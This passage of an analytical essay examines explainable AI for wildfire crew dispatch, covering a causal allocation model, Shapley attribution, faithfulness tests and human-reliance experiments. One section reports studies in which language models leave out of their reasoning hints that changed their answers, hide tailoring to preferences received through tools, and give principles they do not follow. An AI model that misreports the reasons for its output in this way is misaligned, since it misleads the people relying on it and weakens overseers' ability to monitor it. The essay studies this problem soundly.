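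The method can correct only for confounders that are in the data. Suppose a local forecaster warns of a canyon wind that evening, dispatch sends two extra crews, and the fire then spreads quickly. The study uses daily weather data on a 10-kilometre grid, which may not show a wind in one canyon. The crews would then again look less effective than they were. Boussioux and colleagues acknowledge that some bias may remain and that they cannot test the assumptions directly.

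### How much of the crew effect comes from the data

The final dataset has 8,336 fire-days (one fire on one day) from 2015 to 2024, excluding 2019. The researchers left out days when a fire grew by more than 4,000 acres, the 85th percentile, and they state that the result is not a model of extreme fire behaviour. The fires that merged on the Colorado–Utah border in June 2026 would probably be far outside the range of this data. A commander should know about the 4,000-acre limit before she reads any explanation of why the model recommends sending a crew.

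They also removed days with no growth, because a zero in the reports is ambiguous, and ended each fire's record at the first such day. This is a sensible way to deal with bad reporting, but crews probably stopped the fire on some of those days. If so, the model's training data left out much of what suppression achieved.

A "crew" in this model also represents more people than a commander would expect. The program assigns hotshot crews, elite teams of roughly 20 firefighters, but the records cover many kinds of crew and equipment. To get a single unit that fit both, the researchers estimated how many people typically arrive when one more hotshot crew joins a fire, including the other staff and support that come along. They got 63 and converted all personnel to crews at that rate. In an explanation that attributes 50 saved acres to "one more crew", the crew therefore means 63 people, and a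 commander who gets only the 20 hotshots might not save the 50 acres.

The downward slope of the crew effect is also partly an assumption, because the researchers did not allow the third model to show growth rising with extra crews. Few firefighters would object to this rule. But if crews had no effect on some kind of fire, noise would make them look helpful in some estimates and harmful in others, and the rule would keep only the estimates that make crews look helpful.

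The researchers then combined four versions of the model with different sets of inputs. The share of fires for which a version found practically no crew effect ranged from 3% in the smallest version to 38% in the largest. When at least one version found an effect for a fire, the researchers averaged only the versions that did. They regard the near-zero results as a technical failure in which the program never used the crew numbers, and they may well be right. But no version can show crews doing harm, so leaving out those results can only raise the estimated benefit of crews.

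The researchers trained the model on fires up to 2022 and tested it on those of 2023 and 2024:

| Model with all inputs | Typical error (acres) | Share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth from conditions alone | 526 | 0.295 |
| Growth from conditions and crews | 529 | 0.286 |

The typical error here is the root mean square error, which gives large misses extra weight. Always guessing the test fires' average growth would have given an error of about 626 acres, based on these figures. The model does only a little better and leaves about 70% of the variation unexplained. Most of what it can predict comes from conditions, and adding crews as an input made the forecast very slightly less accurate.

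Crews may still be useful despite this result. Conditions already predict about 65% of the variation in crew numbers, which leaves little variation for estimating the crew effect in the third model, and even a correct estimate might barely improve a forecast. But the test cannot confirm the estimate either, so any recommendation to move a crew relies on the part of the model with the weakest evidence.

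### Where the doubled savings come from

Boussioux and colleagues report that optimised crew assignments save roughly twice as many acres as simpler rules. Over the summers of 2023 and 2024, the optimised plans save about 332,000 acres compared with sending nobody. In 2023 they save 4.3% of the area that would otherwise have burned, while the best simple rule saves 2.1%. In 2024 the figures are 2.1% and 1.1%.

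The researchers used the same fitted model to choose the plans and to calculate how much would burn under each one, so all of these savings are simulated. No optimised plan was used on a real fire. The savings are also measured against rules such as "nearest fire first" or "largest fire first", none of which reproduces what dispatchers did in those summers.

The program also had the time and place of every fire that would start in the next two weeks, and a spread forecast that always came true. The researchers call this a best case and expect agencies to rerun the program as new information arrives.

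The optimisation program picks the assignments where the model estimates that crews will save the most. Some of those estimates are too high, and picking the highest ones selects too many of the overestimates, so the program's plans will tend to do worse on real fires than in the model. The simplest rules avoid this problem because they ignore the estimates. The comparison therefore probably makes the optimised plans look better than they are, though nobody can tell by how much without trying them.

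None of this shows that the program would do worse than today's dispatchers. A system that evaluates a hundred fires at once could easily find good options that tired people miss. But an agency that told a commander "this plan doubles the acres saved" would be giving her the model's own estimate of how well its plan would work.

She would also need to know what the program was trying to minimise. In these experiments it was the total area burned after two weeks, with no extra weight for houses, so an acre of remote grass counted as much as an acre at the edge of a town. The researchers note that an agency could change this goal. Until it did, the reason another fire got her crew would always be total area burned, even if her agency administrator had put houses first.

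### Dividing a forecast among its inputs

People often use Shapley attribution to explain the output of a model they cannot read. It scores how much each input contributed to the output by adding the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change that each one makes.

With two inputs the sum is short. Suppose a model forecasts 300 acres of growth for an average fire. With today's wind but average dryness it forecasts 500 acres, with today's dryness but average wind 400, and with both 900. If the wind goes in before the dryness, it adds 500 − 300 = 200 acres. If it goes in afterwards, it adds 900 − 400 = 500. Its attribution is the average:

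$$\phi_{\text{wind}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(500 - 300) + \tfrac{1}{2}(900 - 400) = 350$$

$$\phi_{\text{dryness}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(400 - 300) + \tfrac{1}{2}(900 - 500) = 250$$

The two attributions add up to 600 acres, exactly the difference between the average forecast and today's. The method is appealing mainly because it accounts for the whole difference. It also treats the inputs evenly, since neither gets more credit just for being considered first.

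A commander could still misread the scores. If the wind dropped to average, the forecast would fall by 500 acres, not the 350 credited to wind, because dryness adds much less without strong wind. Of the extra 600 acres, 300 appear only when wind and dryness occur together, and the method splits those equally between the two. The scores also depend on which fire is used for comparison. Against a typical August fire rather than an average one, today's dryness might score close to zero.

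Shapley attribution also reflects any confounding in the model. For the simple regression of the four fires, it would give the two fires with the most crews a large positive score for crews, wrongly suggesting that the crews made those fires worse.

Boussioux and colleagues used Shapley attribution to find which inputs best predicted past crew numbers. The main ones were the fire's current area and the weather, so they inferred that dispatchers had based their decisions mainly on these. That is a reasonable guess, but the attribution shows only which inputs the model used. If dispatchers were responding to threatened homes, and large fires tended to threaten more homes, the fire's area could still get a high score.

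An explanation also depends on the cases and data used to produce it. *From Black Box to Insight* (Vu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to models that predict whether a wildfire will occur, a different task from recommending how to fight one. It used only fires that the models had predicted correctly, to keep its charts consistent and reliable, but a commander would learn more from the fires that the models missed. About a third of the land temperature readings in its Mediterranean data were missing and were replaced with an average, so an attribution could give credit to a temperature that nobody had measured.

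An attribution for fire A's growth explains only that forecast, but a crew recommendation also depends on fire B, travel times and when crews have to rest. Fire A's commander may have a crew sent elsewhere because of a change at a fire she has never heard of, and no score for her own fire's wind or slope would show that.

The allocation program comes closer to answering her question. As it runs, it calculates what a crew is worth, in acres, at each fire on each day. If a crew is worth 50 acres at the other fire and 30 at hers, that is a direct reason to move it. These values are approximate because they come from a simplified version of the problem that allows fractions of a plan. They also depend on the estimated effect of crews, so they are no more reliable than that estimate.

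### Two crews to fire A or one

A contrastive explanation would use the same kind of comparison. Suppose there are three crews and two fires, and the model forecasts this much growth by tomorrow:

| | One crew | Two crews |
|---|---|---|
| Fire A | 450 acres | 400 acres |
| Fire B | 280 acres | 250 acres |

Two crews at A and one at B gives 400 + 280 = 680 acres. One at A and two at B gives 450 + 250 = 700. The program recommends the first plan, and the screen could read:

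> **Send the third crew to fire A rather than fire B.** It would save 50 acres at A and 30 at B.

This explanation is short, true to the model and easy to check against what the commander knows, but it doesn't show how close the decision is. The plans differ by 20 acres, while the real model's typical error for one fire on one day was 529 acres, more than 26 times as much. An error that large does not by itself show that the recommendation is no better than a coin toss.

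That does not follow, because much of the error may be the same under both plans. Suppose the wind at fire A is stronger than forecast and the fire grows 300 acres more than expected, however many crews are there. The totals are then 980 and 1,000, and the first plan is still better by 20. In the formula for $\hat\mu(x)$, the part that depends only on conditions, $\hat g(X)$, is the same for both plans, so subtracting one total from the other cancels it and leaves only the difference in crew effects, 50 − 30 = 20.

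How much of the error cancels depends on how closely the errors of the two plans move together, which statisticians measure with a correlation. If each fire has a typical error of 529 acres and the two fires' errors are unrelated, each plan's total has a typical error of about 748. The error of the difference would then be:

| Correlation between the two plans' errors | Typical error of the difference (acres) |
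|---|---|
| 0 | 1,058 |
| 0.99 | 106 |
| 0.9999 | 11 |

The same forecast error could therefore make a 20-acre margin meaningless or fairly reliable. Nobody knows which row applies, because once two crews have gone to A, nobody can observe how A would have grown with one. The 529-acre figure came from comparing forecasts with how fires grew under the crews dispatchers actually sent, so it does not measure how well the model compares plans.

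An agency could try to test this by choosing at random whenever two plans came this close. By the usual statistical standards, it would need roughly 22,000 trials of each plan to detect a 20-acre difference against that much variation, and the whole dataset contains only 8,336 fire-days. In practice, nobody will ever verify a 20-acre margin on a single decision.

Sometimes there may be no real reason why the program recommended one plan over another. On the largest problems, it ran out of time with a plan guaranteed only to be within a certain margin of the best possible. For the western states in late July 2023, that margin was 1.15% of the burned area, or more than 5,000 acres. Another plan might have been just as good or better, and the program might have recommended it if it had run for longer. So even if the recommended plan would save 20 more acres than another, that difference would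 be a poor explanation of why the commander got it.

Errors matter most when they do not cancel. If the third crew would actually save 35 acres at A and 40 at B, the better plan is to send it to B, even though the model was off by only 15 acres at one fire and 10 at the other. The commander may have better information about where the crew would save more than the model uses. If she knows that a bridge on the way to A is out and the crew would arrive four hours late, she has a good reason to send it to B, even if she has no opinion about how fast either fire will grow.

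## Testing whether an explanation matches the model or only convinces

A commander who has better information than the model can use that information well only if the explanation on her screen gives the model's real reasons, and she cannot tell whether it does just by reading it. Someone has to test the explanations beforehand by changing the model's inputs and checking whether the output changes as they imply.

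### Three tests on one ridge

Suppose a simple model scores the ridge from 0 to 100 and recommends holding it if the score is above 50. It has three inputs: the wind (light in today's forecast), the grass (damp) and the control line (wide). A wide line stops a fire in light wind, but strong wind blows embers across it. Damp grass slows the fire a little in any wind. A tester can replace some of these inputs with worse ones, such as strong wind, dry grass or a narrow line, and record the score:

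| Inputs left at today's values | Score |
|---|---|
| Light wind, damp grass, wide line | 90 |
| Damp grass, wide line | 40 |
| Light wind, wide line | 80 |
| Light wind only | 20 |
| Damp grass only | 35 |

The screen shows "Hold the ridge because the wind is light." A tester can check this explanation by removing the input given as the reason, the light wind, and seeing how far the score for holding falls. It falls from 90 to 40, and the advice changes to falling back. Removing damp grass instead would lower the score only to 80, so the wind is the better explanation on this test.

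The tester can also keep only the named input and replace all the others. Light wind alone scores 20 and damp grass alone scores 35. Neither score is high enough for the model to recommend holding, but damp grass now scores higher than light wind.

Another test starts from the input instead of the explanation. The tester makes the wind strong and leaves the other inputs unchanged. If the advice changes, the explanation should have mentioned wind, so one that cites only damp grass fails. This test can find a factor that an explanation leaves out, and much of the research on language models uses a version of it.

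The results depend on what the tester puts in place of the real value. The model cannot run without a wind speed, so "removing" the wind means choosing a different speed, and a slightly higher one might barely change the score. Replacing several inputs at once can also create a fire that could never happen, for which the model's score means little. An explanation can pass all three tests even if the model is wrong about fires, as the confounded regression was.

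### Why the tests disagree

The removal test favoured the explanation based on wind, while the keep-only test favoured the one based on grass, for the same model on the same afternoon. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that such reversals can happen even with a well-behaved model. They constructed an example with one model output, four inputs and three rival explanations. One explanation scored best on the removal test, another on the keep-only test, and the third on a test of how well attributions predict the effect of changing each input. A vendor who is allowed to choose the test may therefore also be choosing which explanation scores best.

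They argue that the two tests disagree because they check different claims, so better measurement would not make them agree. A reader can take "because the wind is light" to mean that the advice depends on the light wind, or that light wind is enough to justify it. In the ridge example, only the first is true. Someone has to decide which claim the explanation should make, based on what people will use it for.

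Shanklin and colleagues work through this question for refused loans. American lenders must give rejected applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision, and these must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley attribution to compare the applicant with an approved profile, then listing the factors with the largest attributions.

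The authors give an example with four problems in an applicant's file. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to the risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Missed payments and recent credit applications add their points independently:

| Problem | Shapley attribution | Points removed by correcting it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
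| Recent credit applications | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of existing credit | 2 | 4 |

A notice with room for two reasons would list missed payments and recent applications, but correcting either of the two factors it leaves out would help the applicant more. If the figure for credit use was wrong, she would have no reason to check it.

The legal purpose of these notices is partly to discourage discrimination and partly to help people correct errors and improve their applications. The second purpose is a reason not to use the Shapley ranking here. But ranking by the last column doesn't always work. If a penalty applies when either of two problems is present, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the notice might list neither problem.

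Like the applicant, a commander may be the person best able to spot a wrong input. If wind and dryness matter mainly in combination, a display limited to two reasons could leave out both, and she might not think to compare the forecast wind with the lookout's report. For a decision she can still change, the effect of correcting one input seems a better guide than the Shapley ranking. An engineer who wants to know how much each input contributes to the model's output might reasonably prefer the ranking.

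The purpose of an explanation also affects which case to use for comparison. The Wells Fargo researchers' illustration used a strong applicant as the approved profile, while Shanklin and colleagues favour someone who only just qualified, since that shows the applicant where she fell short. On the ridge, the equivalent is the nearest set of conditions in which the system would have recommended the road. From that comparison, the commander could learn that the advice changes when gusts pass 25 mph.

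### Hints that language models leave out

A language model, which is a program that generates text, can write a rationale that is much easier to read than a list of attributions. It could make the recommendation and explain it, or put another model's output into words. Most experiments study models that explain their own answers. Many language models now generate written reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and readers may be inclined to treat this as the explanation.

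*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) explains why it may be a mistake to treat a language model's written reasoning as an account of how it reached its answer. Suppose someone is solving a problem on a whiteboard but loses their memory every ten seconds and can add only one word each time. Their notes would help them reach the answer, but would leave out whatever they worked out in their head, and might use abbreviations that a visitor would misread. A language model also generates its reasoning piece by piece, with only the text so far to carry information forward. The text can therefore improve the answer without explaining how the model reached it.

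In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues added biases to the questions they gave language models, such as a suggestion that an expert favoured a particular answer. The biases changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, measured how often this happens. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Anthropic's researchers added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and checked whether the reasoning acknowledged a hint that had influenced the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer than the reasoning that acknowledged it.

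This is a laboratory version of what happened at Mill Road. The hint plays the same role as the six o'clock wind forecast, and the written reasons are about something else.

Young ran a similar experiment on 12 models that anyone can download. He asked 498 questions with and without each hint, and in 10,276 cases a model switched to the wrong answer that a written hint suggested. The models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of these cases, with rates from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since, and his grading program counted a wider range of statements as acknowledgments.

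The percentages depend heavily on the grading method. For the same cases, the first automated method gave 69.7% and a second gave 82.6%. Young compared the methods with each other but not with human judgments. So none of these percentages is precise enough to serve as an error rate for a particular model. The finding that reasoning often omits what changed the answer is more secure, because both studies and both grading methods support it.

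Models omitted some hints more often than others. The reasoning acknowledged an illicitly obtained answer key 79.4% of the time, a Stanford professor's opinion 53.9%, and the model's own supposed earlier answer only 35.5%. Young also cites a logic-puzzle experiment in which DeepSeek-R1 reported harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2%. Logic puzzles differ greatly from fire weather, but the result is a reason to check whether ordinary, useful inputs, such as a wind forecast, are the ones that explanations omit.

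A wildfire assistant would probably fetch its weather data from another program, which could make omissions more likely. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models clues about a person's preferences, such as political views, some in the user's message and others returned by a software tool. The researchers checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter test than whether it mentioned the clue.

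In all 15 models, the decision appeared in the reasoning less often when the clue came through the tool than when it came in a message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. It also appeared less often when the model had to work out the preference from raw material, such as emails, than when a summary stated it. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap between messages and tools. These rates concern preferences and may not apply to weather, but a program that fetches raw weather-station readings would meet both conditions that made omissions more common.

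### Whether an explanation predicts the model

Hint experiments are designed to find failures, so they can miss what an explanation gets right. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. In one task, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. An observer then guesses the model's answer for a patient who differs in only one or two respects, once without the explanation and once with it.

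They measured how much of the observer's possible improvement the explanation delivered. If the observer guessed correctly 80% of the time without it and 86% with it, the gain would be:

$$\frac{86 - 80}{100 - 80} = 30\%$$

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations that other models, even stronger ones, wrote for the same answers. This suggests that the explanations contain some information about the model that an outsider could not supply. However, the observers were language models, so the study does not show that a person could make the same predictions, let alone in ten minutes.

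Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five observers guessed wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between going straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It went straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. An observer who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would go straight on again.

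Misleading explanations were more common when the cases differed in something central to the task. In predictions of people's income, changing education made misleading explanations about 1.4 times as likely, while changing race or sex made no difference. Mayne and colleagues think models have trouble describing how they use the most relevant inputs. On a wildfire, wind would be one of those inputs.

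Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Mayne and colleagues quote, that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness." Mayne's team, which includes a Google DeepMind researcher, proposes its measure to fill that gap. The team's results support using explanations as evidence about a model, but not as a guarantee. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) take a similar position in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They would keep using written reasoning to communicate with people and monitor models, but they argue that anyone who presents it as an explanation should test its faithfulness and publish the result.

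*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) found that faithfulness varied with both the model and the task. Good results on tasks involving patients or incomes would therefore not establish that explanations of control lines are reliable, so a fire agency would need to test explanations on fires.

### What a shorter explanation loses

A commander would normally read only the final answer, and so would miss an influence that the model acknowledges only in its reasoning. In Young's experiment, words that referred to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. These are rough keyword counts, and a text can contain such a word without acknowledging that the hint mattered. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgment, but the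 answers may have left it out because they were short.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation may omit a hint because it is incomplete, not unfaithful, since any readable text must leave out most of a large computation. In some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were judged faithful by other tests. Letting the models write more raised disclosure of the hint to as much as 90% in some settings, which suggests that tight length limits caused many of the omissions. This defence of the models is fair, but it doesn't help much on a fire, because the commander still has only ten minutes.

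Making an explanation smoother can also remove information the commander needs. The four-line display for the ridge showed that the fire could arrive by 3:25 if gusts passed 25 mph. A language model asked for one clear sentence might produce "Hold the ridge, because crews will finish 40 minutes before the fire arrives." If the model's advice depends mainly on those 40 minutes, the sentence would do well in tests that remove that figure or keep only that figure. But the sentence leaves out the wind forecast used to calculate the 40 minutes, and the commander could have corrected that forecast after hearing from the lookout. A tester would have to change the wind itself to discover the omission.

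A short explanation can include the wind, since "Fall back if gusts pass 25 mph" takes only seven words. It is harder to decide which of several hundred inputs to mention. The explanation should include those that could change the advice that afternoon, even if others would make a neater sentence.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a language model putting another model's output into words may omit causes, read too much into them or invent them. They recommend using a fixed format and checking the text before anyone sees it. When a suppression model makes the recommendation and the language model only words it, a program can fairly easily compare the numbers and reasons in the text with the suppression model's output. If the language model makes the recommendation itself, there is no separate calculation to compare the text with.

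### An argument the commander can check

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats usefulness as separate from faithfulness and plausibility. Herrewijnen and colleagues develop that idea by proposing that people evaluate a language model's rationale as an argument, rather than value it for revealing how the model reached its conclusion.

A rationale can help a wildfire commander even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its recommendation. Suppose the rationale for the ridge is that crews will finish the line by 3:30. The commander radios the crew boss, who expects to finish at 4:15. She has found a serious problem with the plan, whether or not the finishing time affected the model's score. A rationale could also remind her of nine houses she had forgotten, or give her a clear way to brief the crews.

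However, checking the stated reasons cannot reveal a missing one. The commander at Mill Road knew that the road was wide, but that did not show her that the recommendation depended on a wind forecast. If the rationale led her to believe wrongly that the system favoured wide roads, she might trust it at the next one when its wind forecast was wrong again.

Herrewijnen and colleagues accept part of this objection, since they also write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon." Whether this conflicts with valuing a rationale only as an argument depends on how much the commander can check. If she confirms the finishing time by radio, she is acting on the crew boss's word, but if she has no time to call, she is relying on the system, and the real reasons for its recommendation matter. An unfaithful rationale is therefore most dangerous in the fastest decisions, when she has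 the least opportunity to check it.

A fluent language model could also write a good case for the road. If that case is as convincing as the one for the ridge, the case for the ridge is no evidence that the recommendation is right. Some research finds that such rationales persuade people even when the answer is wrong. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest having the model supply arguments and leave the decision to a person, which resembles Miller's proposal to show evidence without a recommendation. This is the best use of a checkable rationale, because without a recommendation, the rationale can't misreport the reasons for one. The model's selection of arguments could still mislead the commander.

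After the fire, "the road was wide and crews could reach it" may accurately explain what persuaded the commander to fight at Mill Road. But anyone who relied on it to explain the system's advice would examine the wrong input when trying to fix the model.

An agency might also ask a language model to write up the commander's own reasons. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) argues that a model can predict people's choices and write plausible reasons for them without identifying why they made those choices. A model told that the commander held the ridge can write a sensible reason for holding it, but it could have written one for holding the road too. Her approval would not show that the draft is accurate, because a tired commander could sincerely sign a reason she never had. Wang cites research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes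 the experimenters had secretly altered.

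## Experiments on AI explanations under time pressure

An explanation can match a model exactly and still not help anyone decide. Researchers test this by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it. There seem to be no such experiments on wildfire commanders, so the nearest evidence comes from trauma doctors, pathologists, tutors and crowdworkers (people paid to do short tasks online).

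### Trauma doctors with two minutes to decide

Mastrianni and colleagues tested 35 medical staff, nearly all doctors, from six American hospital systems. In each of 12 simulated cases, participants decided whether an injured child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed neurosurgery. Each case began with a recorded briefing of about 90 seconds, followed by a 30-second countdown for answers.

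Three of the cases had no AI. In another three, a display collected the findings during the briefing and marked the abnormal ones. In the other six, the same display also gave a risk estimate and a recommendation when the briefing ended. The researchers simulated the AI and deliberately made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

With information and a recommendation, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times the odds without AI (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). With information alone, they were 1.26 times the odds without AI, but the interval ran from 0.79 to 1.98, so there may have been no effect. A direct comparison of the two displays was also inconclusive, so these results do not establish that adding a recommendation to the information improved decisions.

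The timing of the answers raises another doubt. These are the shares of correct decisions:

| Display | Final answer given during the briefing | Final answer given afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 55% |
| Information | 55% | 65% |
| Information and recommendation | 64% | 68% |

The two AI displays were identical until the briefing ended, yet doctors who had settled on an answer by then were right 64% of the time with one display and 55% with the other. The recommendation had not yet appeared, so it cannot have helped them. Doctors who corrected a mistake after seeing it are counted separately, which raises the accuracy of the group that had already settled, but this happened in only 16 of 408 decisions. Part of the apparent benefit may therefore be due to chance.

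In about a third of the decisions due to receive a recommendation, the doctor answered and moved on before it appeared. Klein's fire officers also settled on an action early. A wildfire system that waits for the latest reports may give better advice, but the commander may have already sent her crews by the time it arrives.

No display in this experiment gave a recommendation alone, so the results cannot show the effect of adding information to one. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a better design for measuring that effect, in which people see the AI's prediction before its explanation.

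Mastrianni and colleagues also surveyed 19 doctors about what such a system should display. Seventeen wanted a recommendation, and only three wanted to know how well the model performed. This weakens the case for prioritizing a tested record over an explanation. However, 12 participants in the experiment ignored the recommendations, some because they knew nothing about how the system was trained.

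### How researchers measure reliance

Researchers measure over-reliance by how often people follow wrong advice, but this can overstate the effect of the advice because some people would have made the same mistake without it. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked trained tutors to judge whether another tutor had praised a student effectively. The tutors followed 66% of the AI's wrong answers. On those same questions, they made mistakes 52% of the time when they saw no advice, so the advice accounts for only about 14 of the 66 percentage points.

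Under-reliance is the opposite mistake, rejecting advice that is right.

Some experiments record an answer both before and after the advice, which allows two more precise measures. Suppose a commander's first choice is wrong and the AI is right on 20 occasions. If she switches on 12 of them, her relative AI reliance is 60%. Suppose her first choice is right and the AI is wrong on 10 other occasions. If she keeps her choice on 7 of them, her relative self-reliance is 70%. Higher is better for both. Someone who always followed the AI would score 100% on the first and zero on the second.

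When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far it moves towards the advice:

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{|\text{final} - \text{own}|}{|\text{final} - \text{advice}| + |\text{final} - \text{own}|}$$

If a pathologist estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the pathologist has given the advice a weight of 0.5. This weight does not measure whether the advice was good.

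### Hotel reviews against the clock

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 crowdworkers to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People get about 55% of these right on their own, little better than guessing. Each participant judged 24 reviews and could change each answer after seeing the AI's. The researchers picked the reviews so that the AI was right on half.

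One group saw only the AI's answer. A second group also saw highlighting from LIME, an attribution method, on the words that counted most towards that answer. A third group read a reason written by ChatGPT. The researchers gave ChatGPT the answer and asked for an explanation, and it could have explained the opposite answer too. Its reasons were plausible, but they could not be faithful to the original judgment because ChatGPT had no part in it.

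Participants earned a 50-cent bonus for each correct answer. On some reviews they also lost 80 cents for a wrong answer, and on others they had to answer within 30 seconds to earn the bonus.

Without the extra pressure, ChatGPT's reasons worked best. People who read them were more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was right and to keep their own when they were right. An explanation with no connection to the model therefore helped more than one meant to report what the model had used. This may be because it is easier to write a good argument for a correct answer.

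The time limit removed that advantage. Both measures fell significantly among people reading ChatGPT's reasons, and they fell in the LIME group too. People in these two groups seem to have become worse at telling good advice from bad. Haduong and Smith conclude instead that hurried people relied more on the AI, and one participant wrote, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it." But if everyone had done that, they would have accepted more of the right advice too, and these two groups accepted less. They also took only about 20 seconds, though they had 30.

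The threat of losing money made people spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but it hardly improved their accuracy. Extra care may not help people who cannot check whether the advice is right.

### Pathologists with ten seconds

Hurried experts also seemed to rely on AI more. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) tested 28 pathology specialists, more than half with over 15 years' experience. The specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. For half of the images in each round, they saw a ten-second countdown and the image blurred before the countdown ended, but late answers still counted.

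The average weight on the AI's advice was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it. The difference was statistically significant, but greater reliance may not explain all of it. The formula counts any change from the earlier estimate, even one in the wrong direction. If a pathologist first says 40%, the AI says 60% and the final answer is 30%, the weight is 0.25, although the pathologist has moved away from the advice. Hurried estimates probably vary more from one occasion to the next, which would raise the weight even if nobody looked at the AI's advice.

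Rosbach and colleagues also found that experts gave the AI's estimate more influence when it was close to their own mistaken one. They had expected time pressure to make this worse, but it seemed to weaken the tendency slightly.

Agreement between a commander and the AI is dangerous on a fire if both have used the same morning forecast. An explanation could show her how old the forecast is, but she may not read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people spent much less time on the AI's suggestion and its explanation when the AI agreed with their first choice.

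Every AI estimate in the pathology experiment came with an explanation, made up of two example cells and optional coloured dots on the cells the model had counted, so the results don't show whether the explanation helped. But the dots are easy to check, since a pathologist can see at once if one is on the wrong kind of cell.

### Written reasons persuade people either way

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 crowdworkers used short profiles of real people to predict either whether a student would pass a class or whether an adult earned more than a certain income. The language model GPT-4o supplied predictions that were right about 70% of the time. Some participants saw only the prediction, and others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

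None of the explanations made a significant difference to accuracy. But participants followed the AI significantly more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction, and much of the increase seemed to come from cases where the prediction was wrong. Extremely persuasive explanations had a weaker effect, possibly because participants found them unconvincing. So an agency could not prevent over-reliance just by telling a language model to keep its explanations neutral.

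Participants also took longer to answer after the extremely persuasive explanations. The text appeared word by word, and the researchers started the clock only once all of it had appeared, so the real delay was longer than the one they measured. Participants had no time limit.

The tutoring experiment by Chen and colleagues shows both sides of this persuasion. It compared 47 tutors with 48 crowdworkers, and the AI was right 80% of the time:

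| | Tutors, AI answer only | Tutors, answer and written reason | Crowdworkers, AI answer only | Crowdworkers, answer and written reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 66.0% | 75.0% | 75.5% | 79.7% |
| Rejected right advice | 20.6% | 15.6% | 13.4% | 11.5% |
| Seconds per question | 5.9 | 10.3 | 6.9 | 11.9 |

Written reasons made both groups more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. The tutors' overall accuracy rose from 70.3% to 72.6%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Highlighting the relevant words had no clear effect on reliance and added about as much time as the written reasons did.

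Even that small gain depended on the AI being right most of the time. When tutors saw the reason, they accepted 5 percentage points more of the AI's correct advice and 9 points more of its incorrect advice. If those shifts held, the gain would disappear at an AI accuracy of about 64%, and below that the explanation would do more harm than good. A suppression model tested in moderate weather could fall below such a threshold on a very windy day, and its written reasons might still sound just as convincing.

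### How the debate began

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out a flaw in the experiments that had convinced many researchers that explanations improve decisions. In one earlier study, people spotted 51% of fake reviews on their own and 75% with the AI's help, which was still below the 87% the AI spotted alone. Because the AI was so much more accurate than the people, anything that made them agree with it more often would have raised their score.

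Bansal and colleagues used an AI about as accurate as the participants. They tested 1,626 people on beer reviews, book reviews and logic questions from a law school entrance test. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations added no significant benefit over showing only the AI's confidence. Explanations often improved accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong.

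A pilot for that study also tested explaining the rival answer. This led to less over-reliance than explaining only the AI's answer, as supporters of contrastive explanation might hope, but slightly lower overall accuracy.

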